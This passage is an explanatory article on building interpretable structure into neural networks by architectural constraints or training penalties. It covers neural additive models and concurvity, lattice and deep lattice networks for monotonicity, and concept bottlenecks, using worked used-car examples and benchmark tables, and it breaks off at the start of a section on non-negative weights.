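# Built-in constraints and penalties for interpretable structure in neural networks

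## What is the difference between building a structure in and penalising its absence?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns a list of numbers, such as a car's age and mileage, into one or more other numbers, such as its price. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights and adds constants, then applies a simple fixed function, the activation, to the results. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, write a standard network as a chain of these two steps in alternation.

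During training, an optimiser changes a network's weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Nothing in this procedure favours weights that a person could understand. The universal approximation theorem, which *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) takes as its starting point, states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. Many of these functions fit the examples about equally well but behave quite differently away from them.

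Researchers who want an interpretable network need more than a low loss. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. A designer can choose an architecture in which every possible network obeys such a constraint, or keep the architecture unchanged and penalise violations during training.

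### Two used cars

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model that estimates the value of a used car from inputs that include the distance driven. If everything else stays the same, more kilometres should never raise the value. A model trained on a small number of noisy sales may still break this rule.

Two invented car sales illustrate the difference. A car with 50,000 km of mileage sells for €10,000, and an otherwise identical car with 60,000 km sells for €10,400, perhaps because the buyer was in a hurry. The straight line through both sales fits them perfectly, and the predicted price rises by €400 for every 10,000 km.

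Writing the slope of the line as −w² builds the rule in, because the slope is then zero or negative whatever value the optimiser finds for w. The best fit here is w = 0, which gives a flat line at €10,200 that misses each sale by €200.

To penalise instead, leave the slope s free and charge for it when it is positive. With s in hundreds of euros per 10,000 km, the best line of slope s has a total squared error of (4 − s)²/2, so the optimiser minimises

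(4 − s)²/2 + λ · max(0, s).

At λ = 1 the minimum lies at s = 3, and the estimate still rises by €300 per 10,000 km. At λ = 3 it rises by €100. At λ = 4 and above, the line is flat, the same line that the built-in version produced.

So the two routes can end at the same function, but only the built-in constraint guaranteed beforehand that the line would not slope upwards. The −w² line could not have done so for any pair of sales. The penalised line was flat because of λ and these particular prices. If the second car had sold for €11,000, λ = 4 would have left a rise of €600 per 10,000 km. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that a penalty coefficient sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another, not the level that either reaches.

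### The two routes in general

Let θ be a network's trainable weights, f(x; θ) its output on input x, and L(θ) the task loss, the part of the training loss that measures errors on the task.

A built-in constraint, which many authors call a hard constraint, is a property that the architecture gives the network for every setting of θ. Training still minimises only L(θ), but the optimiser can reach only functions with the property, so it never has to trade accuracy against structure. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a network whose monotonicity holds "for all parameter values". The network achieves this partly by passing certain coefficients through an exponential, which, like the −w² above, turns an unrestricted number into one with the right sign. Gupta and colleagues instead impose inequalities on the parameters themselves, so the property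 holds for every setting that the inequalities permit.

A penalty, or soft constraint, is a term in the training loss that grows when the network violates the wanted property. The optimiser searches all the functions that the architecture can express and minimises

L(θ) + λ · V(θ),

where V measures the violation and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts against the task loss. For properties such as "the slope is never negative", Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, give the usual form of V. Take the quantity that must not be negative, here the slope, and call it C(x). At each of a set of points compute max(0, ε − C(x)), where ε is a small safety margin, and average the results. A straight line has one slope everywhere. A deep network has a different slope at every input, and the average covers only the points that someone chose to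 include.

One training problem can use both a constraint and a penalty. Rudin and colleagues write the general task as minimising the average loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. They count the choice of model form, such as a decision tree or a particular neural architecture, among the constraints. Ustun and Rudin (2014) had already made this distinction in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, where soft qualities "may be sacrificed for greater accuracy" and hard ones are "absolutely required".

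The word "constraint" has a broader meaning in optimisation, which can mislead. Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalties suit preferences and that anything non-negotiable should enter training as a constraint with a stated level, such as a requirement that at least half of the weights be zero. Some ways of meeting such a requirement exclude violations by design. Others, including the method they use as an illustration, adjust the penalty weight during training until the requirement holds. This enforces the requirement more strongly than a fixed λ does. As they concede, however, a constraint that depends on data can hold on the training examples and fail on new ones, which means that it is not built in.

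A guarantee, finally, is a statement about the network that someone has proved for all inputs in a stated domain. A measurement on samples, however many, is not one. The distinction comes down to what the word "all" covers:

- Under a built-in constraint the property holds for all θ and all x in the domain, and the proof is complete before training starts.
- After training with a penalty, one has a single θ and a measured violation at finitely many x. The property may well hold everywhere, but nobody has shown it.

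Another approach, certification, is to train the network first and then use a solver to prove the property for the particular θ that training produced. Gupta and colleagues list two more strategies from the older literature on monotonic models, correcting the labels before training and repairing violations afterwards. The main distinction remains that penalties discourage violations while architectural constraints exclude them (*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, 2026).

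### Four structures

Additivity means that the output is a sum of functions of one input each, possibly after a fixed transformation. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here E[y] is the expected value of the target, β is a constant, g is the fixed transformation, known as the link function, and each fᵢ is a shape function, which one can plot as a curve. A reader with all the curves and β has the entire model and can work out any prediction by hand. The formula rules out interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In an additive model of car prices with no link function, another 10,000 km lowers the predicted price of a small hatchback and a luxury saloon by the same number of euros. If g is a logarithm, it lowers both prices by the same percentage.

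A function is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with all the others fixed, never lowers the output. In the notation of Sartor and colleagues, a ≤ b implies

f(x₁, …, a, …, x_d) ≤ f(x₁, …, b, …, x_d),

with a and b in the position of the chosen input. For a quantity that should push the output down, such as kilometres, one reverses the sign of the input first. Monotonicity gives a person much less to read than additivity does. The size of the effect can vary with every other input, and there need be no curve to plot. What it offers is something to rely on: the direction of the effect, for every car. That matters for acceptance as well as for safety. Ustun and Rudin point out that the signs in many fitted linear models contradict what experts in the field believe, because the inputs are correlated, and that monotonicity constraints bring the model back into line with those beliefs.

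Sparsity can refer to a model's inputs or to its weights. A model that is sparse in its inputs ignores some of them altogether, so the derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ is zero everywhere for each ignored input j, and a person can rule those inputs out as reasons for a prediction. A network that is sparse in its weights has at most k nonzero weights, but it may still use every input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set most weights to zero so that each neuron, a single unit of a layer, has only a few connections. This is meant to let a person trace a calculation from unit to unit. To explain the appeal of small models in general, Ustun and Rudin cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once.

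The last structure is prediction through named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two,

ŷ = f(ĉ), with ĉ = g(x),

where g (no relation of the link function) maps the raw input x to a short list of concept values ĉ, and f computes the prediction ŷ from that list alone. In one of their applications x is an x-ray of a knee, the concepts include bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. The units that hold ĉ form a concept layer. A radiologist can read their values, overwrite one that looks wrong and see how the prediction changes.

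This model combines both approaches. The prediction can depend on x only through ĉ, because f has no other input. But the unit labelled "bone spur" has to learn to respond to bone spurs, so Koh and colleagues train the units to match labels that people supplied. In the version that trains both parts together, they minimise the task loss plus λ times the error on the concepts. As λ shrinks towards zero, this becomes ordinary training, in which f still receives only ĉ but the units are no longer pushed to match their labels.

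### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

"This network is guaranteed to be monotonic" is an incomplete sentence, and so is the same claim about any other structure.

The two approaches differ in the inputs over which the property holds. Suppose a model's estimate of a car's value should fall as mileage rises, but no car in the training data had run more than 200,000 km, and someone asks for the value of a taxi with 450,000. A penalty on violations between pairs of training cars covers at most those pairs, as Gupta and colleagues note. Sartor and colleagues likewise describe penalties on dataset samples as enforcing monotonicity only within the training distribution, and Min and Azizan warn particularly about inputs far outside it. Building the property into the architecture removes this dependence on the data. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues,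 2026), the property then holds at every point of the function's domain, in or out of the training distribution. The domain must still be specified. The look-up tables of Gupta and colleagues assume that each input lies within fixed bounds, and their guarantee does not apply beyond them. A guarantee of direction also does not make the estimate accurate, since the taxi's estimated value could fall with every further kilometre and still be far too high.

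A built-in constraint guarantees a property only for the quantities it applies to. Suppose the model receives photographs of the car. An encoder, an unconstrained network that turns raw inputs into features, produces a score for the car's condition, and a monotonic layer turns the score into a price. The price is guaranteed never to fall as the score rises, but repairing a dent is not guaranteed to raise the score. This problem hardly arises with a table of meaningful inputs such as age and mileage, because the features are the raw inputs. In images, sound and text, as Rudin and colleagues observe, a single pixel or word is of little use on its own, so any readable structure has to sit on top of features that the network has learned. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their features are. When an additive model uses a link function, the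 sum is additive in the features, but the probability or price that the user sees generally is not.

A model can have the required property without helping a person learn what they wanted to know. A model that gives every car the same price satisfies monotonicity. Any model with only one input is additive, so requiring additivity rules out none of them. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a rule with a thousand well-defined conditions, which no human could reason through.

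This last question is hard to settle by inspecting a concept layer. The prediction may provably pass only through a unit named "bone spur", while that unit also carries information about the image that its name does not cover, a problem called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that when leakage happens, the final part of the network relies on the leaked information rather than on the concepts. The radiologist who overwrites the unit's value then changes more than what the model registers about bone spurs.

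## How does a neural additive model guarantee additivity, and what do its plots tell a reader?

The additive structure comes from statistics, where Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed generalised additive models (GAMs) in 1986. For the shape functions they used splines, smooth curves pieced together from polynomials, and fitted one curve at a time to what the others left unexplained. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and others later built the curves out of many small decision trees, an approach now called the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Agarwal, Caruana and colleagues then proposed the neural additive model (NAM), in which each curve is a neural network.

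### One small network per feature

A NAM for used cars would have one subnetwork for age, another for mileage, and so on. Each subnetwork takes in a single number, xᵢ, and outputs a single number, the value of the shape function fᵢ at xᵢ. Agarwal and colleagues tried two subnetwork designs, one with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and one with a single hidden layer of 1,024. The model adds the outputs to a constant β, known as the bias, and then applies the inverse of the link function g to get the prediction. The optimiser trains all the subnetworks together on the error of the final prediction, as in any other network.

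Unlike an ordinary network, a NAM has no connections between the subnetworks, and the guarantee of additivity follows from their absence. Hold the mileage at m and change the age from a to a′. The total changes by

f₁(a′) − f₁(a),

and m does not occur in this expression. The same argument works for any feature, any setting of the weights and any input. That is the whole proof. It does depend on the sum being the last step before the link function, since further additive layers on top would let the features interact again.

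The architecture puts no limit on the shape of the curves, but training may limit it. Real data contain jumps. In MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records, the predicted risk of death jumps at certain levels of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. Agarwal and colleagues found that standard networks tend to smooth such jumps away, so they designed a unit that multiplies its shifted input by e^w instead of w. A small change in the weight w then makes the curve much steeper. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reports that later work suggests ordinary units do better in practice.

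After training, one centres each feature's curve by subtracting the average of fᵢ over the training examples and adding that average to β. This leaves every prediction unchanged. Zero on the vertical axis now means the feature's average contribution in the training data, so a reader can see whether a given car's age raises or lowers its prediction relative to that average.

### One prediction by hand

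Suppose a NAM estimates the probability p that a car will fail its yearly inspection. The usual link function for a probability is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which turns p into log-odds. Let the bias be −2.0. For one particular car, a reader looks up three values on three invented curves:

| Feature | Value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 12 years | +1.1 |
| Mileage | 180,000 km | +0.6 |
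| Time since last service | 2 months | −0.3 |

The total is −2.0 + 1.1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.6, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

Each subnetwork in a neural additive model (NAM) has only one input, so a curve drawn finely enough records everything the subnetwork can do and could replace it. This is why Agarwal and colleagues call the plots "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction". They contrast the plots with methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model to a complicated network's behaviour around one example and may misrepresent what the network computes.

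The contributions add only on the log-odds scale. If lowering the mileage from 180,000 km to 40,000 km reduces the mileage contribution from +0.6 to −0.4, the twelve-year-old car's total falls from −0.6 to −1.6 and its probability from 35% to 17%, a drop of about 19 percentage points. For a newer car with an age contribution of −1.5 and everything else equal, the same change in mileage lowers the total from −3.2 to −4.2 and the probability from 3.9% to 1.5%, a drop of about 2.4 points. The log-odds fall by 1 in both cases, and the odds shrink by the same factor, about 2.7. But the change in probability depends on the car's age, so this additive model has an interaction between age and mileage on the scale that most people think in. Readers therefore can't use the heights of the curves to conclude that a feature "adds ten per cent" to the probability.

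### What additivity costs in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with other models on four datasets using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other four and tests it on that part. The figures below are averages over the five rounds. They show the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC; 1 is perfect) for the two classification tasks and root-mean-square error (lower is better) for the two regression tasks.

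| Model | MIMIC-II, deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Credit card fraud (AUC) | California Housing, prices (error) | FICO, credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
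| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

Additivity hardly worsened the results on MIMIC-II, where the NAM and the unrestricted network differ by 0.002 and each model's results vary by 0.008 or 0.009 from round to round. On California Housing, the NAM's error is 14% larger than the unrestricted network's, a gap many times the variation between rounds.

The likely reason is geography. The dataset locates each district by longitude and latitude, and the NAM's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. But Redding, a much smaller city some 300 km north of San Francisco, has almost the same longitude and so receives the same longitude contribution. The latitude curve can lower Redding's predicted price, but only by lowering the prediction for every other place at that latitude by the same amount. In an additive model, the change in price from Redding's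 latitude to San Francisco's has to be the same at every longitude, so the two curves can't adjust the price for one city alone.

The EBM's result supports this reading, because the EBM learns its curves in a completely different way under the same restriction, and its error was nearly the same as the NAM's. But XGBoost, which can use interactions, closed less than half of the gap, so the gap's size also depends on how well each method fits this dataset.

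To capture interactions, one can add functions of two features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and display them as heat maps. The result, called a GA²M, is no longer strictly additive, so its guarantee is weaker. Age may now interact with mileage, but there can still be no three-way interaction between age, mileage and engine size. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) selects the features and pairs during training, because the number of possible pairs soon becomes unmanageable.

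### Additive models on current benchmarks

Four datasets are a thin basis for judging accuracy, but later benchmarks are larger. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets with realistic prediction tasks from 1,053 candidates. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. At default settings, the EBM scored 1202 and LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program that can use any interaction, scored 1206. After tuning and ensembling (combining several versions of a model), the EBM reached 1292 and LightGBM 1532. With that lead, LightGBM should win on about four datasets out of five. If anything, the EBM's scores overstate how well a purely additive model would do, because EBMs normally include some pairwise terms.

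It did not include a NAM. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, write that NAMs trail even simple unrestricted networks.

Meanwhile the best black-box models have widened their lead. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a newer version of the leaderboard, with the same number of datasets and 99 methods. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM has an Elo rating of 1410 there, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1957. With that gap, Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat LightGBM on about 24 datasets out of 25. Most of the top places go to tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on a great many tables so that they need little or no training on a new one. Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so 1410 does not mean that LightGBM has become worse since 2025.

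GA²Ms did better in two other comparisons. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, ran a spline model with one-feature and pairwise terms on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. Without tuning, it came 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. Versions with only one-feature terms did worse on every dataset they tried. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, fitted the foundation model TabPFN to each dataset, used it to find promising interactions, and gave the best four to an EBM. Among six models ranked by mean absolute error, this EBM had an average rank of 2.26, behind TabPFN at 1.63 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. Their datasets were small, with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features. Some of the selected interactions also involved three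 features, and these are harder to plot than pairwise ones.

A restricted model might have an advantage where training data are missing. To test this, Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of the middle of datasets, trained on what remained and tested on the missing part. They measured R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for. Over 22 datasets, their model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's, and it fell less on 18 of them. Two datasets, laptop prices and treasury data, account for more than 60% of the total difference. On a dataset of used Fiat 500s, the additive structure did not help, and LightGBM lost less. These results are some evidence of a benefit, but additivity does not guarantee accuracy in such gaps. Dimitriadis and colleagues also show curves with pronounced bends in regions where there were no data to justify them.

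### One set of predictions, several sets of plots

An additive model's plots describe the model exactly, but other plots might describe an equally good model, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. This problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability, can arise even when the model is perfectly accurate. Because of it, Zhang and colleagues urge caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

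The mildest case concerns constants. For any number Δ,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = (f₁(x₁) + Δ) + (f₂(x₂) − Δ).

In the inspection example, raising the whole age curve by 5 and lowering the whole mileage curve by 5 would leave every prediction unchanged, but age would look like a serious risk at any value and mileage would look protective. Centring the curves removes this ambiguity, because only one choice of constants gives every curve an average of zero.

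Pairwise terms have a similar freedom. The heat map for age and mileage can absorb some or all of the age curve without changing the predictions. Orthogonality constraints prevent this by requiring the pairwise term to average to zero along each of its two inputs, so any effect that a single feature can account for must appear in that feature's own curve.

Neither remedy helps when the features themselves are related. Take a fleet in which every car has driven exactly 15,000 km a year, and in which cars lose €1,000 of value a year. Here are three additive models of the loss in value:

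- Age costs €1,000 a year, and mileage has no effect.
- Mileage costs €1,000 per 15,000 km, and age has no effect.
- Each year of age adds €500, and each 15,000 km costs €1,500.

The three models make the same prediction for every car in the fleet. All three can be centred and have exact plots, but one model's plot shows cars gaining value with age. For a three-year-old taxi with 300,000 km, the models predict losses of €3,000, €20,000 and €28,500.

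The term for this is concurvity. It arises when some function of one feature can be imitated by a sum of functions of the others,

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

One can then add any multiple of hᵢ to the curve of feature i and subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the curve of feature j, and the predictions will barely change. More flexible curves make it easier to approximate hᵢ with the sum of the hⱼ, so neural networks make the problem worse than splines did.

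Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it with artificial data, where the right answer is known. The target depends directly on three features, x₁, x₅ and x₆, plus noise. Another feature, x₃, has no direct effect, but x₅ is x₃ squared plus a little noise. The test error was 0.528 for a NAM that received x₁, x₅ and x₆, 0.539 for one that received x₃ instead of x₅, and 0.521 for one that received all seven available features. The noise in the target alone accounts for an error of about 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible, and the difference between the first two is about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the second model would attribute x₅'s effect to x₃ and expect the target to stay the same if x₅ were changed, and they could not detect the mistake from the model's error or plots.

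### A penalty on top of the constraint

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, try to remove the ambiguity during training. They add to the task loss the term λ · R, where

R = average over all pairs i < j of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|.

Corr is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, so R lies between 0 and 1. If every pair of nonzero curves had a correlation of exactly zero on the data, none of the curves could be a combination of the others, so concurvity would be impossible. Siems and colleagues saw no efficient way to restrict the search to such functions, so they used a penalty. Their model is additive for any λ, but its curves may still be correlated because training balances the penalty against prediction error.

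In one test, the target was equal to x₁, and x₂ was an exact copy of x₁. An ordinary NAM spread the effect over both features. With the penalty, the NAM used only one, and a moderate λ achieved this without loss of accuracy. When x₂ instead had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the penalised NAM tended to use x₁, the correct feature. Siems and colleagues conclude that, of two additive models with similar accuracy, the one with less concurvity is preferable.

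With exact copies, though, the choice between x₁ and x₂ was arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues object that a tidy model which uses only one of two interchangeable features hides that the other would have worked as well. In the fleet of cars, the penalty would rule out the third model, where age and mileage have opposite effects. Either of the first two could still be chosen, and the plots would not show that there had been an alternative.

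Their other objection is that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If z is equally likely to be positive or negative, then z and |z| have a correlation of zero, although z determines |z|. Siems and colleagues came across this themselves in their second test, where x₁ was such a z and both x₂ and the target were |z|. The penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but the values of one curve were then roughly the absolute values of the other.

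Zhang and colleagues build their counterexample on the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. As λ grew, the NAM's two curves became less correlated but kept a nonlinear dependence, and it remained hard to read off what either feature contributed. They suggest penalising a measure that also registers nonlinear dependence. It is a fair objection to treating low correlation as a stand-in for interpretability. As evidence about concurvity it is less clean, because the function contains an interaction that no additive model can represent. Raising x₁ increases the output at a rate of 0.9 while x₁ is the smaller of the two and lowers it at a rate of 0.1 once x₁ is the larger. No single curve for x₁ could be right, whatever the penalty.

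### Showing more than one model

To address doubts about individual curves, Agarwal and colleagues trained an ensemble of NAMs and drew every member's curve as a faint line in the same plot, with background shading to mark where the data are dense. On MIMIC-II the lines spread apart where there were few patients. This spread shows the reader where data are sparse, and it can also reveal concurvity if different random starting points lead to different curves. Agreement between the lines is less informative, because all members share one training procedure, which may produce the same solution every time among many that fit equally well. Each plot also shows only one feature, so a reader cannot see that the members with a steep curve for age are the ones with a flat curve for mileage.

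Thielmann and colleagues rely on feature dropout, as Agarwal and colleagues did. It switches off randomly chosen features during training, so each feature's curve sometimes has to predict the target alone. This pushes the curve for age towards a single solution, the average value of cars of each age. But where age and mileage rise together, that average includes the effect of mileage, so readers need to know that the curve doesn't show the effect of age alone.

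Zhang and colleagues prefer to show the ambiguity rather than remove it. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Zhang and colleagues write that a single model that training reliably reproduces may be enough for automating a decision, because predictable behaviour is what matters there. For learning from the data, they consider it the best current compromise to give experts a set of well-fitting models and let them choose using knowledge that the data do not contain. A mechanic or a car dealer could immediately reject the third model of the fleet, in which age adds value. A designer who has this knowledge beforehand can also require that the predicted value never rise with age or mileage, which excludes the third model but still allows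 the other two.

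## How do lattice networks and sign-constrained networks guarantee monotonicity?

To keep a car's predicted value from rising with mileage, the designer of an additive model only has to make one curve monotonic. Without additivity, the effect of mileage can depend on the other inputs, so the slope must never be positive for any combination of them. Even checking this is hard for nonlinear functions in general. Designers therefore use functions for which a finite list of simple inequalities guarantees monotonicity.

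### A table with interpolation

A lattice stores a function's values at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them, much as people once looked up sines in the back of a textbook. Take two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the grid consist of just the four corners of the unit square. The trainable parameters are the four corner values, and the output is

f(x₁, x₂) = f(0,0)·(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + f(1,0)·x₁(1 − x₂) + f(0,1)·(1 − x₁)x₂ + f(1,1)·x₁x₂.

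The products that multiply the corner values are the interpolation weights. They are never negative and sum to 1, and each one grows as the point moves towards its corner. At the point (0.5, 0.2), the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order of the formula.

With D inputs there are 2^D corners. The weight φₖ(x) of corner k is a product with one factor per input: x_d if the corner lies at 1 in input d, and 1 − x_d if it lies at 0. Writing θₖ for the value at corner k, the function is

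f(x) = Σ θₖ φₖ(x).

This function is generally curved in x, because the weights are products of inputs, but it is linear in θ. The weights are fixed numbers for any given training example, so finding the corner values with the least squared error is ordinary linear regression on the φₖ. This problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Eric Garcia and Maya Gupta proposed this method, lattice regression, in 2009. According to Gupta and colleagues, people had previously fitted some other model and copied its values at the grid points into a table, which ignored the errors that interpolation would add.

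Each parameter is also easy to interpret because it is the model's output for a particular input. A finer grid applies the same formula within each of its cells. Gupta and colleagues found that two grid points per input were a good default for most prediction tasks, although earlier work on colour printers used 17 × 17 × 17 tables.

### The corner theorem

Gupta and colleagues prove that a lattice is monotonic in input d exactly when every pair of neighbouring corners that differ only in input d is in order. That is, the value at the corner with x_d = 1 must be at least as large as the value at the corner with x_d = 0. (They prove a strict version, with "greater than" throughout, and then allow equality.)

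The inequalities are necessary because all the interpolation weight at a corner falls on that corner's value, so the function equals it there. If a pair of values is out of order, increasing the input along the edge between their corners lowers the output.

To see that they are sufficient, group the terms of f into such pairs, k and k′. The two weights in a pair have the same factors except for input d. If αₖ is the product of the factors they share, the pair contributes

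αₖ · [θₖ(1 − x_d) + θₖ′ x_d],

and the slope of the whole function in input d is

∂f/∂x_d = Σ αₖ (θₖ′ − θₖ).

The αₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the slope at any point inside the cell is a weighted average of the slopes along its parallel edges. If every difference θₖ′ − θₖ is zero or positive, the slope is therefore zero or positive at every point of the domain.

### One pair out of order

Let x₁ be a car's newness and x₂ its condition, both from 0 to 1, and suppose that training on a few odd sales produced these corner values for the price:

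| | Old (x₁ = 0) | New (x₁ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect condition (x₂ = 1) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Poor condition (x₂ = 0) | 0 | 0.4 |

Multiplying out the interpolation formula gives

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.4x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

so the slope in x₁ is 0.4 − x₂. Among cars in poor condition, newer ones get a higher price. Above x₂ = 0.4 the slope turns negative, and a new car in perfect condition is priced 0.6 below an old one. Someone who tested the model only on cars with x₂ below 0.4 would find nothing wrong.

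The corner values show that f is not monotonic in newness. For condition, both inequalities hold, since 1 ≥ 0 and 0.4 ≥ 0.4. For newness, f(1,0) ≥ f(0,0) holds because 0.4 ≥ 0, but f(1,1) ≥ f(0,1) fails because 0.4 is less than 1.

Raising f(1,1) to 1 repairs the table. The slope in x₁ becomes 0.4(1 − x₂), which is never negative. The repair that changes the corner values least, in the sense of squared differences, sets both offending values to their average, 0.7. This gives

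f(x₁, x₂) = 0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ − 0.4x₁x₂,

with the same slope in x₁. A designer who wrote the model as a polynomial and simply required positive coefficients would also get a monotonic function, but would have ruled this one out because of the −0.4. The corner inequalities exclude only functions that break the rule.

In training, Gupta and colleagues minimise the usual loss over all corner values that satisfy the inequalities, and the problem remains convex. Making the function monotonic in all D inputs requires D · 2^(D−1) inequalities, or 4 for two inputs and 80 for five. The same inequalities also guarantee monotonicity with simplex interpolation, a faster method that uses only D + 1 of the corners around each point. In their case studies, with up to sixteen inputs and hundreds of millions of training examples, monotonic lattices were about as accurate as random forests, which are large collections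 of decision trees.

### Deep lattice networks

A single lattice can't take many inputs because each additional input doubles the number of corners. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) instead uses many small lattices, with other simple layers between them.

The inputs first pass through calibrators, which are one-dimensional lattices. Each calibrator is a piecewise linear function that maps a number to a value between 0 and 1, and it is monotonic if its values at successive grid points never decrease. A linear embedding then forms separate weighted sums of the monotonic inputs, using non-negative weights, and of the other inputs, using unrestricted weights. An ensemble of lattices combines these sums, with each lattice taking a few of them. This sequence of layers can be repeated.

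The guarantee holds because a monotonic function of a monotonic function is also monotonic. Suppose a lattice receives one signal that depends on newness and another that depends on paint colour. The corner inequalities apply only to the newness signal, so the lattice's output can go up or down with colour. Because that output also depends on newness, every later layer must be monotonic in that output. You et al. apply this rule from layer to layer. They also prove that multilinear lattices stacked directly on one another, with no shared inputs, can represent only functions that one large lattice could also represent, so the extra flexibility must come from the layers in between.

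A gradient step in training may break the inequalities, so after each step the program projects the parameters, moving them to the nearest values that satisfy all the inequalities. In a linear embedding it sets negative weights to zero. In a calibrator it averages neighbours that are out of order, so that 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9. The repair of the car table to 0.7 and 0.7 was also a projection. Larger lattices need an iterative solver, which You and colleagues stop at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so a pair of corners could in principle stay very slightly out of order. Anyone can check the finished model by comparing its corner values.

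Calibrators also clip any input outside the grid's range to the nearest limit. A taxi with 450,000 km therefore gets the same estimate as an otherwise identical taxi at the upper limit. The estimate is still monotonic beyond that limit, but only because it no longer changes with mileage.

You and colleagues tested their networks on a public dataset about income and on three tasks from a large internet company. These are the results on test data:

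| Model | User intent (accuracy) | Income above $50,000 (accuracy) | Rater score (squared error) | Usefulness of a result (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 72.48% | 86.08% | 1.2096 | 65.26% |
| Crystals | 72.01% | 85.87% | 1.2109 | 65.13% |
| Min-max network | 72.02% | 84.63% | 1.3447 | 63.65% |
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | – | – | 1.3939 | 62.88% |

Crystals are an earlier design with a single layer of small lattices, and a preliminary analysis chooses which inputs share a lattice. The deep networks beat Crystals by less than half a percentage point, and on rater scores they needed 81,601 parameters, while Crystals needed 1,980. Every model in the table guarantees monotonicity, so the comparison doesn't show how the guarantee affects accuracy.

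These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that companies have deployed lattice methods in production ranking systems. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) uses the open-source package TensorFlow Lattice. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) applies the networks to forecasts of whole probability distributions, which must be monotonic by definition because the probability of staying below a threshold can't fall as the threshold rises.

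### Non-negative weights

The network that came last in both tests that included it has the simplest guarantee of all. It is an ordinary network whose weights are all zero or positive, an idea that goes back to Archer and Wang in 1993. Each layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b),

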